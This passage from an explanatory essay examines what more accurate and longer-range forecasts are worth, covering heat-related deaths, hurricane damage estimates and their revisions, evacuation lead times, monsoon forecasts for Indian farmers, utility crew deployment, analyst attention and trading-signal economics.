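| Above 30°C | 6 | 46 | $0.0 billion |
| All | 365 | 2,243 | $2.1 billion |

A forecast error does the most harm on extremely hot days, but the average American experiences only six of them a year, so most of the lives saved by more accurate forecasts are saved on days with ordinary weather.

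The negative values are hard to reconcile with the assumption that people use forecasts as well as they can, since such people could ignore the extra accuracy. Replacing the negative values with zero would nearly double the total, to $3.9 billion. The assumption may also be wrong. If people underestimate the danger of heat, the precautions prompted by a better forecast would be worth considerably more than they cost, and the true net benefit would be closer to the gross one. The $2.1 billion estimate is the better one to compare with spending because it is meant to account for both benefits and costs, but it is much less certain than its standard error of $0.4 billion suggests.

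### Valuing hurricane forecasts without seeing the preparations

The cost of a hurricane is similarly hard to add up because it includes what people spend preparing as well as the damage, and nobody records every boarded window and evacuation. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) developed a way to value better forecasts without that record. The figures here come from their February 2026 revision unless stated otherwise.

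They study the 31 hurricanes that made landfall in the continental United States from 2005 to 2022. For each one, they reconstruct the official wind forecasts for the last three days before landfall and 1,000 variations based on forecasters' errors over the previous five years. From these, they calculate every county's expected wind speed and its standard deviation, which measures the forecast's uncertainty at the time.

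Their early results show that forecasts influence preparation and damage. Counties with forecast winds above 30 metres per second received $36 million more in federal money for emergency protection than counties with forecasts below 5. When forecasters underestimated the wind, the extra damage grew faster than the error. Where they underestimated it by 4 to 6 metres per second, a county's damage was $47 million higher than in counties with the same actual wind and an accurate forecast. Where they underestimated it by 8 to 10, damage was over $220 million higher and federal recovery spending over $20 million higher.

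To turn this into a value for better forecasts, Molina and Rudik imagine a single decision-maker who chooses how much protection to buy, aiming to minimise the average total of protection costs and later damage. Write D for the damage, e for the forecast error after subtracting any consistent bias, and σ for the standard deviation of e. The argument then has four steps:

1. A small fall in σ changes the best amount of protection slightly. The decision-maker had already found the cheapest amount, so a slight change leaves the average total almost unchanged. The analyst can therefore treat protection as fixed and look only at damage.
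2. With protection fixed, a smaller σ makes large errors rarer. If errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), average damage falls by Cov(D, e²)/σ³ per unit reduction in σ. The covariance measures how strongly damage and squared error rise together.
3. A regression of damage on squared error has the slope β = Cov(D, e²)/Var(e²). For a normal distribution, Var(e²) = 2σ⁴.
4. Substituting one into the other gives a marginal value of 2σβ.

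For the electricity supplier who lost $10 for each squared megawatt of error, β is $10 and the marginal value is $20σ. Molina and Rudik estimate that β for hurricane forecasts is about $5.5 million in counties with hurricane-force winds, and they find no benefit from better forecasts elsewhere. The average σ in their data is 1.4 metres per second, so reducing it by one metre per second would be worth 2 × 1.4 × $5.5 million, or about $15 million per county per hurricane. The average σ includes many counties far from the storm. σ is larger where forecasters expect strong winds, so the marginal value is higher there.

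The US government set up the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project in 2007, after the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. Average errors in wind speed forecasts had been falling by 0.4% a year and have since fallen by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik calculate how uncertain the forecasts for 26 later hurricanes would have been at the old rate of progress, and conclude that the faster progress cut total costs by 19%, an average of $2 billion per hurricane. Having hurricane forecasts at all must be worth much more, since this estimate covers only the acceleration since 2007.

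### Why the hurricane estimate fell from $5 billion

These estimates have changed considerably between drafts. In October 2022, Molina and Rudik put the cost reduction since 2009 at 5%, worth hundreds of millions of dollars per hurricane. By May 2023, they had raised it to 18% and billions of dollars. A December 2023 draft gave 19% and $5 billion, figures that also appear in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts* (2024). The abstract now on the bureau's website gives 23%, though Molina and Rudik still put the average saving at $2 billion.

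Molina and Rudik do not explain the fall from $5 billion to $2 billion, but the changes in their tables largely account for it. Their December 2023 draft covered only 18 hurricanes, those of Category 3 or above and a few others that were very destructive. The 14 that came after 2007 averaged about $21 billion each in recorded damage. The 2026 version records much less damage for most of the same storms. The figure for Katrina, which came before 2007, falls from $215 billion to $111 billion, and Sandy's falls from $58 billion to $29 billion. The average for the 14 drops to about $12 billion, and adding 12 mostly smaller hurricanes lowers it to $9 billion. The estimate of β also falls by nearly half. The percentage saving is similar in both versions, so much lower damage means a much smaller saving in dollars.

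In the newer damage figures, four pairs of hurricanes that struck in the same month have identical totals. Isaias and Laura, both from August 2020, are listed at $12.42 billion each, whereas the 2023 draft listed Isaias at $0.2 billion and Laura at $24.6 billion. The underlying database dates losses only by year and month, so the new figures probably fail to separate these storms properly. It is unclear how much this affects the final estimate. Molina and Rudik report that their results don't depend on any single hurricane, but the changes between drafts are a reason to trust "billions of dollars" more than any specific figure.

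### What people say forecasts are worth

Before these studies, most national estimates came from surveys. The best known, a 2002 survey by Stratus Consulting, asked 381 people about the value of weather forecasts. Shrader and colleagues report its national total as $11.4 billion a year in 2001 dollars, or about $16 billion in 2020 dollars. They also note that the National Weather Service has justified its budget with old surveys of this kind, or with the total size of the industries that weather affects. The second method is worse because it includes losses that no forecast could prevent.

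The Stratus figure matches the $16 billion in the 2022 draft of the temperature study, but this is not evidence that either figure is right, because they measure different things. Stratus asked about the total value of existing forecasts for all purposes, while Shrader and colleagues estimated the value of an improvement for one purpose, before subtracting costs.

The two methods can be compared more directly for hurricanes, because both value recent improvements. Molina and Rudik cite surveys in which households in vulnerable areas valued these improvements at about $300 million a year in total. Their own estimate is $2 billion per hurricane, which for the 26 hurricanes from 2008 to 2022 comes to about $52 billion, or $3.5 billion a year, more than ten times the survey figure.

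Part of the gap may arise because households think mainly of their own losses. Insurers pay for much of the damage to insured houses, and the federal government pays for much of the repair to roads and public buildings, so homeowners' answers would leave out a large part of the benefit. Respondents may also not know how much forecasts have improved. The damage-based estimate has its own weaknesses, but it includes the losses that insurers and the government cover.

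### Benefits compared with budgets

The benefits look large compared with what the United States spends on forecasting. The National Weather Service's budget is about $1 billion a year. WLRN's *Hurricane forecasts have improved dramatically, but federal cuts threaten to stretch NOAA* (2026) reports that the Weather Service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), had $6.7 billion in 2024, and calls the saving of $2 billion per hurricane "a huge return on investment". At $3.5 billion a year, the benefit of faster progress on hurricanes alone would have covered the Weather Service's budget about three times over.

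The Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project spent about $250 million from 2009 to 2019, and the $52 billion is roughly 200 times that. But the project was not solely responsible for the improvement, because forecasters also used satellites, aircraft, computers and global weather models funded from other budgets, including the European Centre's model. Errors might also have begun to fall faster without the project, in which case the old rate of progress is the wrong baseline.

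The return on the next dollar spent on forecasting depends on the value of a small gain in accuracy and how much accuracy the dollar buys. Even a correct ratio of past benefits to past spending would not show this return, and the economic studies estimate only the value of the gain. On the temperature study's figures, reducing the standard deviation of the error by 1% at every temperature would save about 60 lives a year, with a gross benefit of about $570 million and a net benefit of about $60 million. If the improvement cost $30 million a year, it would be a good investment on either measure. At $200 million a year, it would be a good investment only on the gross measure.

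Shrader and colleagues try to compare the benefits of better forecasts with future spending. They put the present value of halving temperature errors from 2025 to 2100 at $112 billion, of which $22 billion comes from climate change. Most of that $22 billion arises because freezing days become rarer, and the estimated net value of more accurate forecasts on those days is negative. Forecast errors fell from about 1.37°C to 1.08°C over the 12 years they studied, and at that pace halving them would take another 22 years. Spending the Weather Service's entire annual budget on this for 22 years would cost $16 billion in present value, so the benefits appear to be seven times the cost.

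However, the $112 billion assumes that errors halve at once in 2025, while the spending would take until about 2047 to halve them. Counting only the benefits after 2047 leaves very roughly $60 billion, which is still well above the cost. A more serious weakness is the assumption that $1 billion a year would keep errors falling at the old pace. The Weather Service does not produce its forecasts alone, and Shrader and colleagues cite figures showing that the US government spent $2.7 billion in 1999 on forecasts and research to improve them. Past spending is also a poor guide to future costs if each further reduction in error is harder to achieve than the last.

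A $100 million budget cut would do little harm if it fell on something that barely affects accuracy, but it could cost far more than it saved if it fell on an essential set of observations. A weather agency can't distinguish these cases using average returns. It could learn more by withholding one kind of observation from its models, measuring how much worse the forecasts became, and multiplying that change by the marginal values above.

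### How far the estimates can be trusted

The gross and net benefits of better temperature forecasts are both proportional to the value placed on a life, so using $5 million instead of $9.5 million would reduce them to about $11 billion and $1.1 billion, respectively. Valuing years of life instead of lives would also give a lower figure, because forecast errors have the strongest effect on people aged 65 or over. A supplement by Molina and Rudik shows that property losses make up most of the damage in the hurricane study, so changing the value of a life would barely affect that total.

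Cause and effect are easier to establish for temperature forecasts. The main concern is that some feature of the weather, such as humidity, might both make temperature hard to predict and kill people directly. Shrader and colleagues add humidity, wind, air pollution and official heat warnings to their analysis one at a time, and the results barely change. Their data also include millions of observations from every season and most of the country.

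The hurricane study's 95,263 observations come from only 31 storms, and three of these (Katrina, Harvey and Sandy) account for about half of the recorded damage. Storms that strengthen suddenly before landfall tend to have large forecast errors and may be unusually destructive. Molina and Rudik control for each county's actual wind and rain, but they have no data on storm surge, the rise in sea level caused by a hurricane. In the supplement, they allow the effects of wind and rain to differ between coastal and inland counties and between the two sides of the storm's path. The results are almost the same, which reduces but does not remove the concern about surge.

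A subtler problem is that Molina and Rudik's regression does not quite match their theory. The formula requires comparing storms that turned out differently after the same forecast, but the regression compares counties that had different forecasts, holding the actual wind constant. They report that a modified method, which they can prove is more closely linked to the theory, gives smaller but qualitatively similar estimates.

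The theory also assumes that whoever decides on protection bears all the costs. A homeowner with good insurance has less reason to put up shutters, and a county that expects federal aid has less reason to prepare. If people protect themselves too little, a change in protection caused by forecasts produces a net gain or loss that the formula leaves out.

Both studies underestimate the total value of better forecasts because they leave out many uses. The temperature study counts only deaths, and the main hurricane estimate counts only better wind forecasts, although flooding causes more than half of hurricane damage. Molina and Rudik also leave out injuries, which a newer model described in FIU News' *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth* includes, along with evacuation costs and the long-term consequences of forecast errors. Neither study covers routine commercial uses, such as planning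 backup power. Grid operators who expect too much wind have to start expensive backup plants at short notice, and those who expect too little pay for backup that nobody needs. The December 2023 draft by Molina and Rudik cites research showing that rain forecasts are valuable to construction firms and help drivers avoid winter accidents.

Some omissions work in the other direction. In the hurricane data, overestimating the wind slightly reduced damage, presumably because people prepared more. Molina and Rudik warn against concluding that forecasters should exaggerate. Needless preparation has costs that their data do not include, and people who have prepared for several storms that never came may ignore the next warning.

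Even if the estimates are right, past gains may not predict the value of future ones. The hurricane formula implies diminishing returns, because the marginal value, 2σβ, falls as σ falls if β is constant. But the abstract of the October 2022 version described the value of hurricane information as having "increasing returns", so the conclusion depends on the model.

β might also rise, partly because people appear to respond more to forecasts they can rely on. Shrader and colleagues find that forecasts affect deaths more in counties where they are usually accurate, and Molina and Rudik find that less uncertain wind forecasts lead to more federal spending on protection. More coastal property would raise the cost of each error, while stronger buildings would lower it. Climate change may make hurricanes both more damaging and harder to predict, which would make each gain in accuracy more valuable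 and harder to achieve.

The estimates in the table should not be added together, because they differ in the improvement valued, the period covered and the definition of benefit.

| Study | Improvement valued | Benefit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrader and colleagues, gross | Halving the standard deviation of day-ahead temperature errors | 2,243 lives, or $21 billion a year | Deaths avoided |
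| Shrader and colleagues, net | The same | $2.1 billion a year | Lower risk of death, minus the cost of precautions |
| Molina and Rudik | Faster progress in hurricane wind forecasts since 2007 | $2 billion per hurricane, or about $3.5 billion a year | Property and crop damage, deaths, federal recovery spending and the cost of protection |
| Household surveys on hurricanes | Recent improvements in hurricane forecasts | About $300 million a year | What households in vulnerable areas say they would pay |
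| Stratus Consulting survey | Having existing weather forecasts at all | $11.4 billion a year (2001 dollars) | What people say forecasts are worth to them |

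## What a longer horizon is worth

The estimates so far measure the value of making forecasts more accurate at a fixed distance from the event, either one day ahead for temperatures or in the last three days before landfall for hurricane winds. A forecast can also improve by reaching the same accuracy earlier, which is valuable because many useful actions take time. With an hour's warning of a hurricane, a family can only move away from the windows. With a day's warning, it can put up shutters, and with three days' warning, a county can evacuate a coastal city. But forecasts made further ahead are less accurate, so people who act early have more options but also face more false alarms and missed events.

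### The best time to act

A simple formula illustrates the trade-off. The numbers are invented, and a and b now stand for lengths of time:

value = (1 − e^(−t/a)) × e^(−t/b)

Here t is the lead time. The first factor is the share of useful preparations that people can finish in that time, which reaches about 63% when t = a. The second is the share of the forecast's usefulness that remains at that lead time, which falls to about 37% when t = b. A value of 1 would mean complete preparation guided by a perfect forecast.

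Suppose a is 2 days and b is 5 days. Acting one day ahead gives a value of 0.32, because there is little time to prepare. Acting five days ahead gives 0.34, because the forecast is poor. The best lead time is t = a ln(1 + b/a), or 2.5 days, which gives 0.43.

If better forecasting raises b to 6 days, the best lead time moves to 2.8 days and the value rises by about 9%. Nearly all of this gain comes from the better forecast, not from acting earlier. A user who kept deciding at 2.5 days would still gain 8.7%, because the curve is almost flat near its peak.

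The value at the best lead time depends only on the ratio b/a, so faster preparation can substitute for better forecasting. Cutting a from 48 hours to 40 would also raise the value by 9%. Regnier (2020) measured a real case in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, using US National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018. In regions where officials need 48 to 72 hours to evacuate, each six hours they cut from that time can lower their false-alarm rate by more than 10%. Improving a county's bus contracts might achieve this at lower cost than launching a new weather satellite.

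### Waiting for the next forecast

The formula assumes that people receive one forecast and commit to a decision. In practice, forecasters issue updates, and users know that the later ones will be more accurate. Millner and Heyen (2017) describe an official who makes initial plans for a hurricane landfall several days away, knowing that tomorrow's forecast may force a costly change. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, point out that the ordinary cost-loss model neglects the value of waiting for a more accurate forecast.

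The port can spend $100,000 to prevent $1 million of damage, so under the ordinary model it should secure its cranes whenever the chance of a storm is above 10%. Three days before a possible storm, the forecast chance is 15%, which is high enough to act. But suppose tomorrow's forecast will either raise the chance to 60% or rule the storm out. These two possibilities must average 15%, so the chance of the 60% forecast is one in four. Even if rushed work tomorrow would cost $200,000, waiting costs the port an average of only $50,000, half the cost of acting today. Acting today is cheaper only if the rushed work would cost more than $400,000.

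Being able to wait also makes a better early forecast less valuable. If forecasters could provide tomorrow's information today, the port would pay $100,000 on one occasion in four, an average of $25,000. This would save an average of $75,000 for a port that otherwise had to decide today, but only $25,000 for one that could wait.

*Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) describes hurricane evacuation as a choice between risks to life and costly false alarms. Officials who wait for a better forecast may not have time to move everyone.

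### Short-range and long-range accuracy

If plans can change as forecasts improve, it is not obvious that anyone needs accurate forecasts of the distant future. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, study this with a model of someone who keeps revising a plan, such as a firm setting its output while prices change. In each period the firm bears two costs:

- a loss that grows with the square of the gap between its output and the best output for that period
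- an adjustment cost, equal to α times the square of the change from its previous output, on the same scale

One large change therefore costs more than several small ones. Raising output by 4 units at once costs 16α, while raising it in four one-unit steps costs 4α. This gives the firm a reason to look ahead. Every period it receives new forecasts of all future periods, and the accuracy of each forecast depends only on how far ahead the forecast period is.

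The firm's best policy is to produce a weighted average of its existing output and the outputs it expects to be best now and in later periods. When adjustment is free (α = 0), all the weight goes on the present. With α = 1 and future losses discounted by 5% a period, existing output gets 39% of the weight, the present 39%, the next period 14% and the one after 5%. At α = 3, which Millner and Heyen regard as fairly large, the firm changes its output much less, because existing output gets 58% of the weight. The present gets 19%, and the next three periods get 11%, 6% and 3%.

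When all forecasts are very poor, a small improvement can be worth more at long range than at short range. There is more uncertainty to remove about the distant future, and an early warning improves every adjustment made before the event. Discounting reduces the value of distant benefits, but if uncertainty grows quickly enough with distance, the first small gain in accuracy is still worth more the further ahead it applies.

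This result reverses once forecasts are reasonably good, because a later forecast can correct an earlier one. Suppose a firm's initial uncertainty about an event has a variance of 1. A long-range forecast with an independent error of the same variance would cut this to 0.5. But if a much better forecast, with an error variance of 1/9, will arrive before the event either way, the firm's final variance is 0.100 without the long-range forecast and 0.091 with it. The long-range forecast still helps the firm start adjusting early, but it barely improves the firm's final estimate.

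Millner and Heyen compare lead times by letting a decision-maker divide a fixed total of forecast precision among them. Precision, their measure of accuracy, is one divided by the error variance. The decision-maker puts most of the precision into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those beyond ten, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is highly uncertain. A period is the interval between forecast updates, so four periods could mean four days for a weather forecast or a year for a quarterly inflation forecast.

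The fixed total is a way of comparing benefits and does not reflect the cost of improving forecasts at each range. Millner and Heyen suggest that better observations can often improve short-range forecasts, whereas long-range forecasts may need new science, which would strengthen the case for working on the short range. But their model also assumes that conditions in different periods are independent and that being wrong is equally costly in every state of the world, and neither assumption suits a city worried about one catastrophic flood.

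The most important restriction is the assumption that the decision-maker can always pay to adjust. A farmer who has sown the wrong crop cannot change it gradually over the season. Millner and Heyen accept that such decisions need forecasts that are accurate at the lead time at which the decision is made.

### A forecast that arrives before planting

In much of India, farmers decide how much land to cultivate and what to grow before they know when the monsoon will start. A late start shortens the growing season. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 1997 to 2022 to estimate that a three-week delay cuts rice yields by 2 to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6%, even when total rainfall is the same.

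A randomised trial in the state of Telangana tested a long-range forecast in 2022 with about 1,240 households. The trial offered the forecast in 100 villages and insurance against a late monsoon in 50, with another 100 villages as a control group. The forecast, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, predicts the start of the local rains about 40 days ahead. When tested on the previous 50 years, it came within a week of the actual date in 37, including all of the last ten.

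Burlig and colleagues expected the forecast to have opposite effects on different farmers, so they first measured when each farmer thought the rains would come. Farmers showed this by distributing ten beans among periods of about two weeks. The forecast then predicted an average start, which was bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon and good news for those who had expected a late one.

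Beliefs in the forecast villages ended up 26% closer to the actual date than in the control villages. Compared with control farmers who had held similar beliefs:

- farmers who had expected a late monsoon raised an index of farm investment by 0.31 standard deviations, cultivating more land and planting more cash crops
- farmers who had expected an average monsoon did not change their investment
- farmers who had expected an early monsoon reduced the index by 0.08 standard deviations, though this could be chance, and cultivated less land

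The difference between the late and early groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. A trial that measured only average investment might have found almost no effect, because the increases and decreases would have largely cancelled out.

Food consumption per person rose by 7%, and an overall welfare index rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Burlig and colleagues compare this with effects of 0.02 for emergency loans and 0.11 for a large irrigation scheme, both of which cost far more than sending a forecast. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon produced more but did not earn clearly higher profits, partly because floods hit many villages in July. Among farmers who escaped the floods, output and profits followed investment more closely.

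The welfare gains are only just statistically significant, and they come from a season in which the forecast was right. In the 13 earlier years when it missed by more than a week, farmers who trusted it might have invested too much or too little, so the average gain over many seasons is probably smaller. The trial also compared a 40-day forecast with no forecast, so it cannot show how much of the gain farmers would have lost with only 20 days' notice. But the farmers changed their land use and crops, which is good evidence that the forecast arrived in time for decisions that a forecast a few days ahead would have been too late to influence.

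Farmers offered little for the forecast, about as much as for insurance that paid up to $190 if the monsoon came very late. They may have expected to hear the forecast free from a neighbour, although a survey of other farmers in the same villages found no sign that the information had spread.

### AI forecasts of the monsoon

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly AI-based forecasts of when their local rains would start. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues built the system by combining two AI weather models with estimates based on the historical record, which were updated each week that the rains had not begun. The system shifts weight from the AI models to the historical record as it forecasts further ahead.

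The combination was necessary because the AI models alone did not reliably beat informed farmers' expectations at the longer lead times. A useful forecast also has to distinguish the real start of the monsoon from a wet spell followed by a long dry spell that can kill seedlings. To make this distinction directly at a lead of 15 days, a model would have to predict rainfall 45 days ahead, which current AI models cannot do. The combined forecast instead uses the historical record of how often an early wet spell at that date was followed by a long dry one.

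From 2000 to 2024, the combined forecasts improved on the updated historical record one, two, three and four weeks ahead, though by less with each added week. In tests on 1965 to 1978, when there were fewer observations to start the models from, they improved on it up to three weeks ahead. The 2025 monsoon was unusual because it reached southern India early and then stalled. Masiwal and colleagues show that both AI models, started on May 20, predicted the early rains and the nearly three-week dry spell that followed.

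These results don't yet show how much the 38 million farmers gained. The AI forecasts extend up to four weeks ahead, while the forecast in the Telangana trial came about 40 days ahead. By the time farmers receive the AI forecasts, they may already have made some of the choices that led to the gains in the trial. But the AI forecasts also provide probabilities and weekly updates, which help farmers decide when to sow.

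### When accuracy does not reach the decision

Before a large storm, electric utilities request repair crews from other utilities, and if they ask late, the crews may already be taken. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* used two AI weather models to predict which US counties would lose power in 2024. Assuming crews went to the tenth of counties with the highest predicted risk, it measured how much of the outage burden fell in those counties during the 72 worst six-hour periods.

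| Days ahead | Share of all outage burden | Share of burden from outages less than a day old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% | 50.6% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| 5 | 23.8% | 34.7% |

Choosing counties by their past outage rates would have captured about 19% of all outage burden, and perfect foresight would have captured 89%. The loss between three and five days is clear on both measures, but the loss between one and three days is clear only for new outages, which crews sent in advance can do the most about.

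Waiting to request crews is worthwhile only if enough of them will still be available. A request made three days ahead that secures every crew is worth as much as a request made one day ahead that secures 83% of them (95% interval, 63% to 100%). A utility that expects to get only 60% by waiting should commit early. The 83% figure assumes that a utility short of crews leaves out the counties least at risk. Waiting would be worth less if it left out counties at random.

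The study estimates that committing at three days instead of five was worth $21.7 million over the worst periods of 2024. This assumes that having crews nearby shortens outages by a quarter and that each megawatt-hour of lost power costs customers $1,000. Other plausible assumptions give estimates from $4.3 million to $217 million.

One gain in accuracy did not clearly improve the choice of which counties to send crews to. Adding information about soil, snow and tree cover raised the model's skill at predicting outages one day ahead by 17.5%. The share of outage burden captured rose by only 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from −0.3 to 6.9, and at five days it fell by 2.4 points. The skill score depends on how well the model ranks all 2,491 counties, but crews go only to the top tenth. Much of the new information was also about where trees grow, which helps identify vulnerable counties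 but not where the next storm will strike.

The extra accuracy may still have had value, because the 72 periods came from only 18 weeks of storms and the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. But a utility deciding whether to pay for the improvement should ask for the change in captured burden, since the 17.5% is a poor guide to it.

### How far AI has moved the horizon

Weather forecasts were reaching further ahead long before AI. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) notes that five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, a gain of about one day per decade. According to Google DeepMind (2026), its AI model WeatherNext predicts the track, intensity and wind structure of tropical cyclones three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, a gain the company compares to roughly a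 decade of progress.

In the illustrative formula, making a three-day forecast as good as the old two-day forecast means raising b from 5 days to 7.5. The best lead time then rises from 2.5 days to 3.1, and the value rises by about 20%. Regnier's results give a rough idea of how the extra day could affect evacuations. If false alarms fell by 10% with each of the four six-hour steps between 72 and 48 hours, officials who still decided 72 hours ahead would have about a third fewer false alarms. The actual figure could be quite different, because Regnier studied the official forecasts of 2014 to 2018 and DeepMind compared its model with other models.

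Fortune (2025) reported that Google's model performed best up to 72 hours ahead in its first real-time test, on Hurricane Erin, while evacuation planning depends mainly on forecasts three to five days ahead. This leaves some doubt about the model's performance at those lead times, though one storm is weak evidence of how well it performs in general. The estimate of $2 billion per hurricane from better wind forecasts excludes any benefit at these longer lead times.

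The gains could be larger in countries with poor forecasts. Masiwal and colleagues cite evidence that one-day forecasts in some low-income countries are less accurate than seven-day forecasts in rich ones. Matching the accuracy of rich countries would extend such a country's horizon by more than six days, without any scientific advance.

How much further forecasts can reach depends on how errors grow. If errors doubled every two days, halving the error in the starting conditions would make forecasts useful for two more days, and halving it again would add another two. In the 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that each halving would add less time than the last, because errors in the smallest features of the atmosphere grow fastest and spread to larger ones. If so, forecasts would have a finite limit however good the observations became. Meteorologists usually estimate this limit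 at roughly two weeks for day-to-day weather, though it has not been proven.

The limit applies to the timing and position of individual weather systems. Broad patterns can be predictable for longer because they depend on slower changes, such as in ocean temperature. The monsoon tests are consistent with this. At 16 to 30 days ahead, most models had lost their skill at predicting local rains, but most could still predict the seasonal shift in winds over the whole region better than the historical average. Further gains at long range may come mainly as better estimates of the odds for a season or a region, which can help a farmer choose a crop but not decide which day to spray it.

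### When short-range progress harms long-range forecasts

Better short-range forecasting can also make long-range forecasts worse, because forecasters have limited time. *Does Big Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2020; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024) finds this effect among equity analysts, who predict companies' earnings for investors.

Newer sources of data, such as social media posts, mostly contain information about the near future. Posts about a new phone may help an analyst predict next quarter's sales, but they are little help in predicting profits five years from now. Such data make short-term information less costly to obtain, which gives analysts a reason to shift their attention towards it.

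Suppose an analyst has 40 hours to study a company, and the insight gained about each horizon grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. If both horizons are equally rewarding, the analyst spends 20 hours on each. Now suppose new data make every hour of short-term research yield 50% more insight. The analyst does best by spending about 28 hours on the short term and 12 on the long term. Short-term insight rises by 76%, but long-term insight falls by 22%, so a pension fund that reads only the long-term forecasts is worse off.

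In the model of Dessaint and colleagues, long-term forecasts become less informative only if earnings are not too persistent and analysts find it hard enough to divide their attention between short and long horizons. When a company's earnings change slowly, research on next quarter also helps to predict later years. An analyst who can easily work on both horizons has less reason to neglect either.

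Dessaint and colleagues tested the prediction with forecasts by sell-side analysts, who work for brokers and banks. They measured how much of the uncertainty about a company's earnings a forecast removes at each horizon, how this changed over the long run, and how it varied with analysts' exposure to social media data. Short-term forecasts became more informative and long-term forecasts less informative. The comparison by exposure is more persuasive than the long-run trend, because many other things that affect long-term forecasts, including how quickly industries change, also shifted over the period.

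Short-term traders may lose little from this exchange, or even welcome it, since trading signals lose their value with age anyway. But companies planning factories or drug trials can't cheaply revise those projects when a better forecast arrives. *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment* finds that firms with long-term projects invest more when investors' long-term information improves, especially if their managers pay close attention to the current share price. Cheap short-term data could therefore reduce long-term investment even as the average forecast becomes more accurate.

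## How better predictions earn trading profits, and why the profits fade

In most of the decisions so far, a forecast that barely improved on the long-run average was worth very little. A forecast whose correlation with demand was 0.02 would save the electricity supplier $4,000 × 0.02², or $1.60 a day. A trader could build a successful fund on a forecast that weak by using it to place thousands of bets and choosing how much to stake on each. But the profits usually shrink once other traders have the same forecast.

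### Why a tiny edge can pay

Investors often judge a fund that tries to beat a benchmark, such as a stock index, by its information ratio. This is the average amount by which the fund beats the benchmark in a year, divided by the standard deviation of that amount. In 1989 Grinold proposed a formula for it, the "fundamental law of active management", which Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, gives as:

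information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

The information coefficient is the correlation between the forecasts and the returns that follow, minus the part of each return that comes from the benchmark. Breadth is the number of independent bets the fund makes in a year.

With a correlation of 0.02 and 2,500 bets a year, the information ratio is 0.02 × 50 = 1.0. Raising the correlation to 0.03 raises the ratio to 1.5. If every bet wins or loses the same amount, that increase in correlation means being right on 51.5% of bets instead of 51%. For a fund whose yearly gain over its benchmark has a standard deviation of $50 million, the expected gain rises from $50 million to $75 million. If the yearly gains follow a normal distribution, the fund's chance of falling behind the benchmark in any one year drops from 16% to 7%.

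The square root comes from wins and losses cancelling out. Suppose a single bet earns 2 cents on average, with a standard deviation of $1, which makes it hardly better than a coin toss. Over 2,500 independent bets, the average gains add up to $50. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of bets, so it also comes to $50, and the ratio of average gain to standard deviation is 1. To raise that ratio to 1.5 without improving the forecasts, the trader would need 5,625 bets a year.

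In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) used language models to judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, then simulated buying the stocks with good news and betting against those with bad news. GPT-4's portfolio made money on 58% of days, and the older GPT-3.5's on 56%. Their Sharpe ratios (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return) differed much more, at 2.97 and 1.66. GPT-4's average daily return was only slightly higher, at 0.34% against 0.29%, so most of its advantage came from lower risk. Its risk was probably lower because of greater breadth, since GPT-4 identified about 20 stocks a day to bet against and GPT-3.5 only about six.

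The most common mistake in applying Grinold's law is to count every stock as a separate bet. Bank shares, for instance, tend to rise and fall together, so bets on 50 banks may amount to only a few independent ones. If the profits on 2,500 equal bets, each with a standard deviation of $1, had a correlation of just 0.01 with one another, the standard deviation of the total would be about $255 instead of $50, and the information ratio would fall from 1.0 to 0.2.

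Skill also varies over time. Suppose a manager ranks 1,000 stocks every month, and the monthly correlation between forecasts and returns averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The simple law gives a yearly information ratio of 2.2. Menchero describes a more general formula by Ding and Martin, in which the monthly ratio cannot exceed 0.02/0.08 = 0.25, or about 0.87 a year, however many stocks the manager adds. In *Active Risk and Information Ratio*, Qian and Hua recommend estimating the ratio this way. A manager close to this limit would gain more from steadier accuracy than from extra stocks.

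The law also assumes that the fund can hold whatever portfolio the forecasts imply. Many funds are not allowed to bet against stocks, so they can make little use of a forecast that a stock will do badly. Analysts account for such rules by multiplying the formula by a transfer coefficient between 0 and 1. A coefficient of 0.5 halves both the information ratio and the benefit of any improvement in accuracy.

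A trader also has to know that the edge exists. Over 2,500 bets, the standard error of a measured correlation is about 0.02, as large as the edge. Confirming that a forecast had improved from 0.02 to 0.03 would take roughly 40,000 bets, or 16 years of trading. In the simulations in *Estimation Error and the 'Fundamental Law of Active Management'* (2020), by Michaud, Esch and Michaud, adding stocks, adding variables to the forecasting model and trading more often were often self-defeating, although the law seems to justify all three.

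### Forecasting the whole market

Investors who forecast only the overall stock market make far fewer bets, but even a weak forecast can help them considerably. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, consider an investor who divides money between the market and a safe asset. The investor would otherwise keep a constant share in stocks, but can use a forecast to hold more stocks when the expected return is high and fewer when it is low.

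Write R² for the share of the variance in monthly returns that the forecast explains, and S for the market's monthly Sharpe ratio. The forecast raises the investor's average return above the safe rate by the proportion:

[R²/(1 − R²)] × [(1 + S²)/S²]

If R² is 0.5% and S is 0.11, this is 0.00503 × 83.6, or about 42%. A forecast that leaves 99.5% of the variation unexplained can have such a large effect because R² matters relative to S², which is only 1.2%. S² is small because the market's average reward is small compared with its monthly swings.

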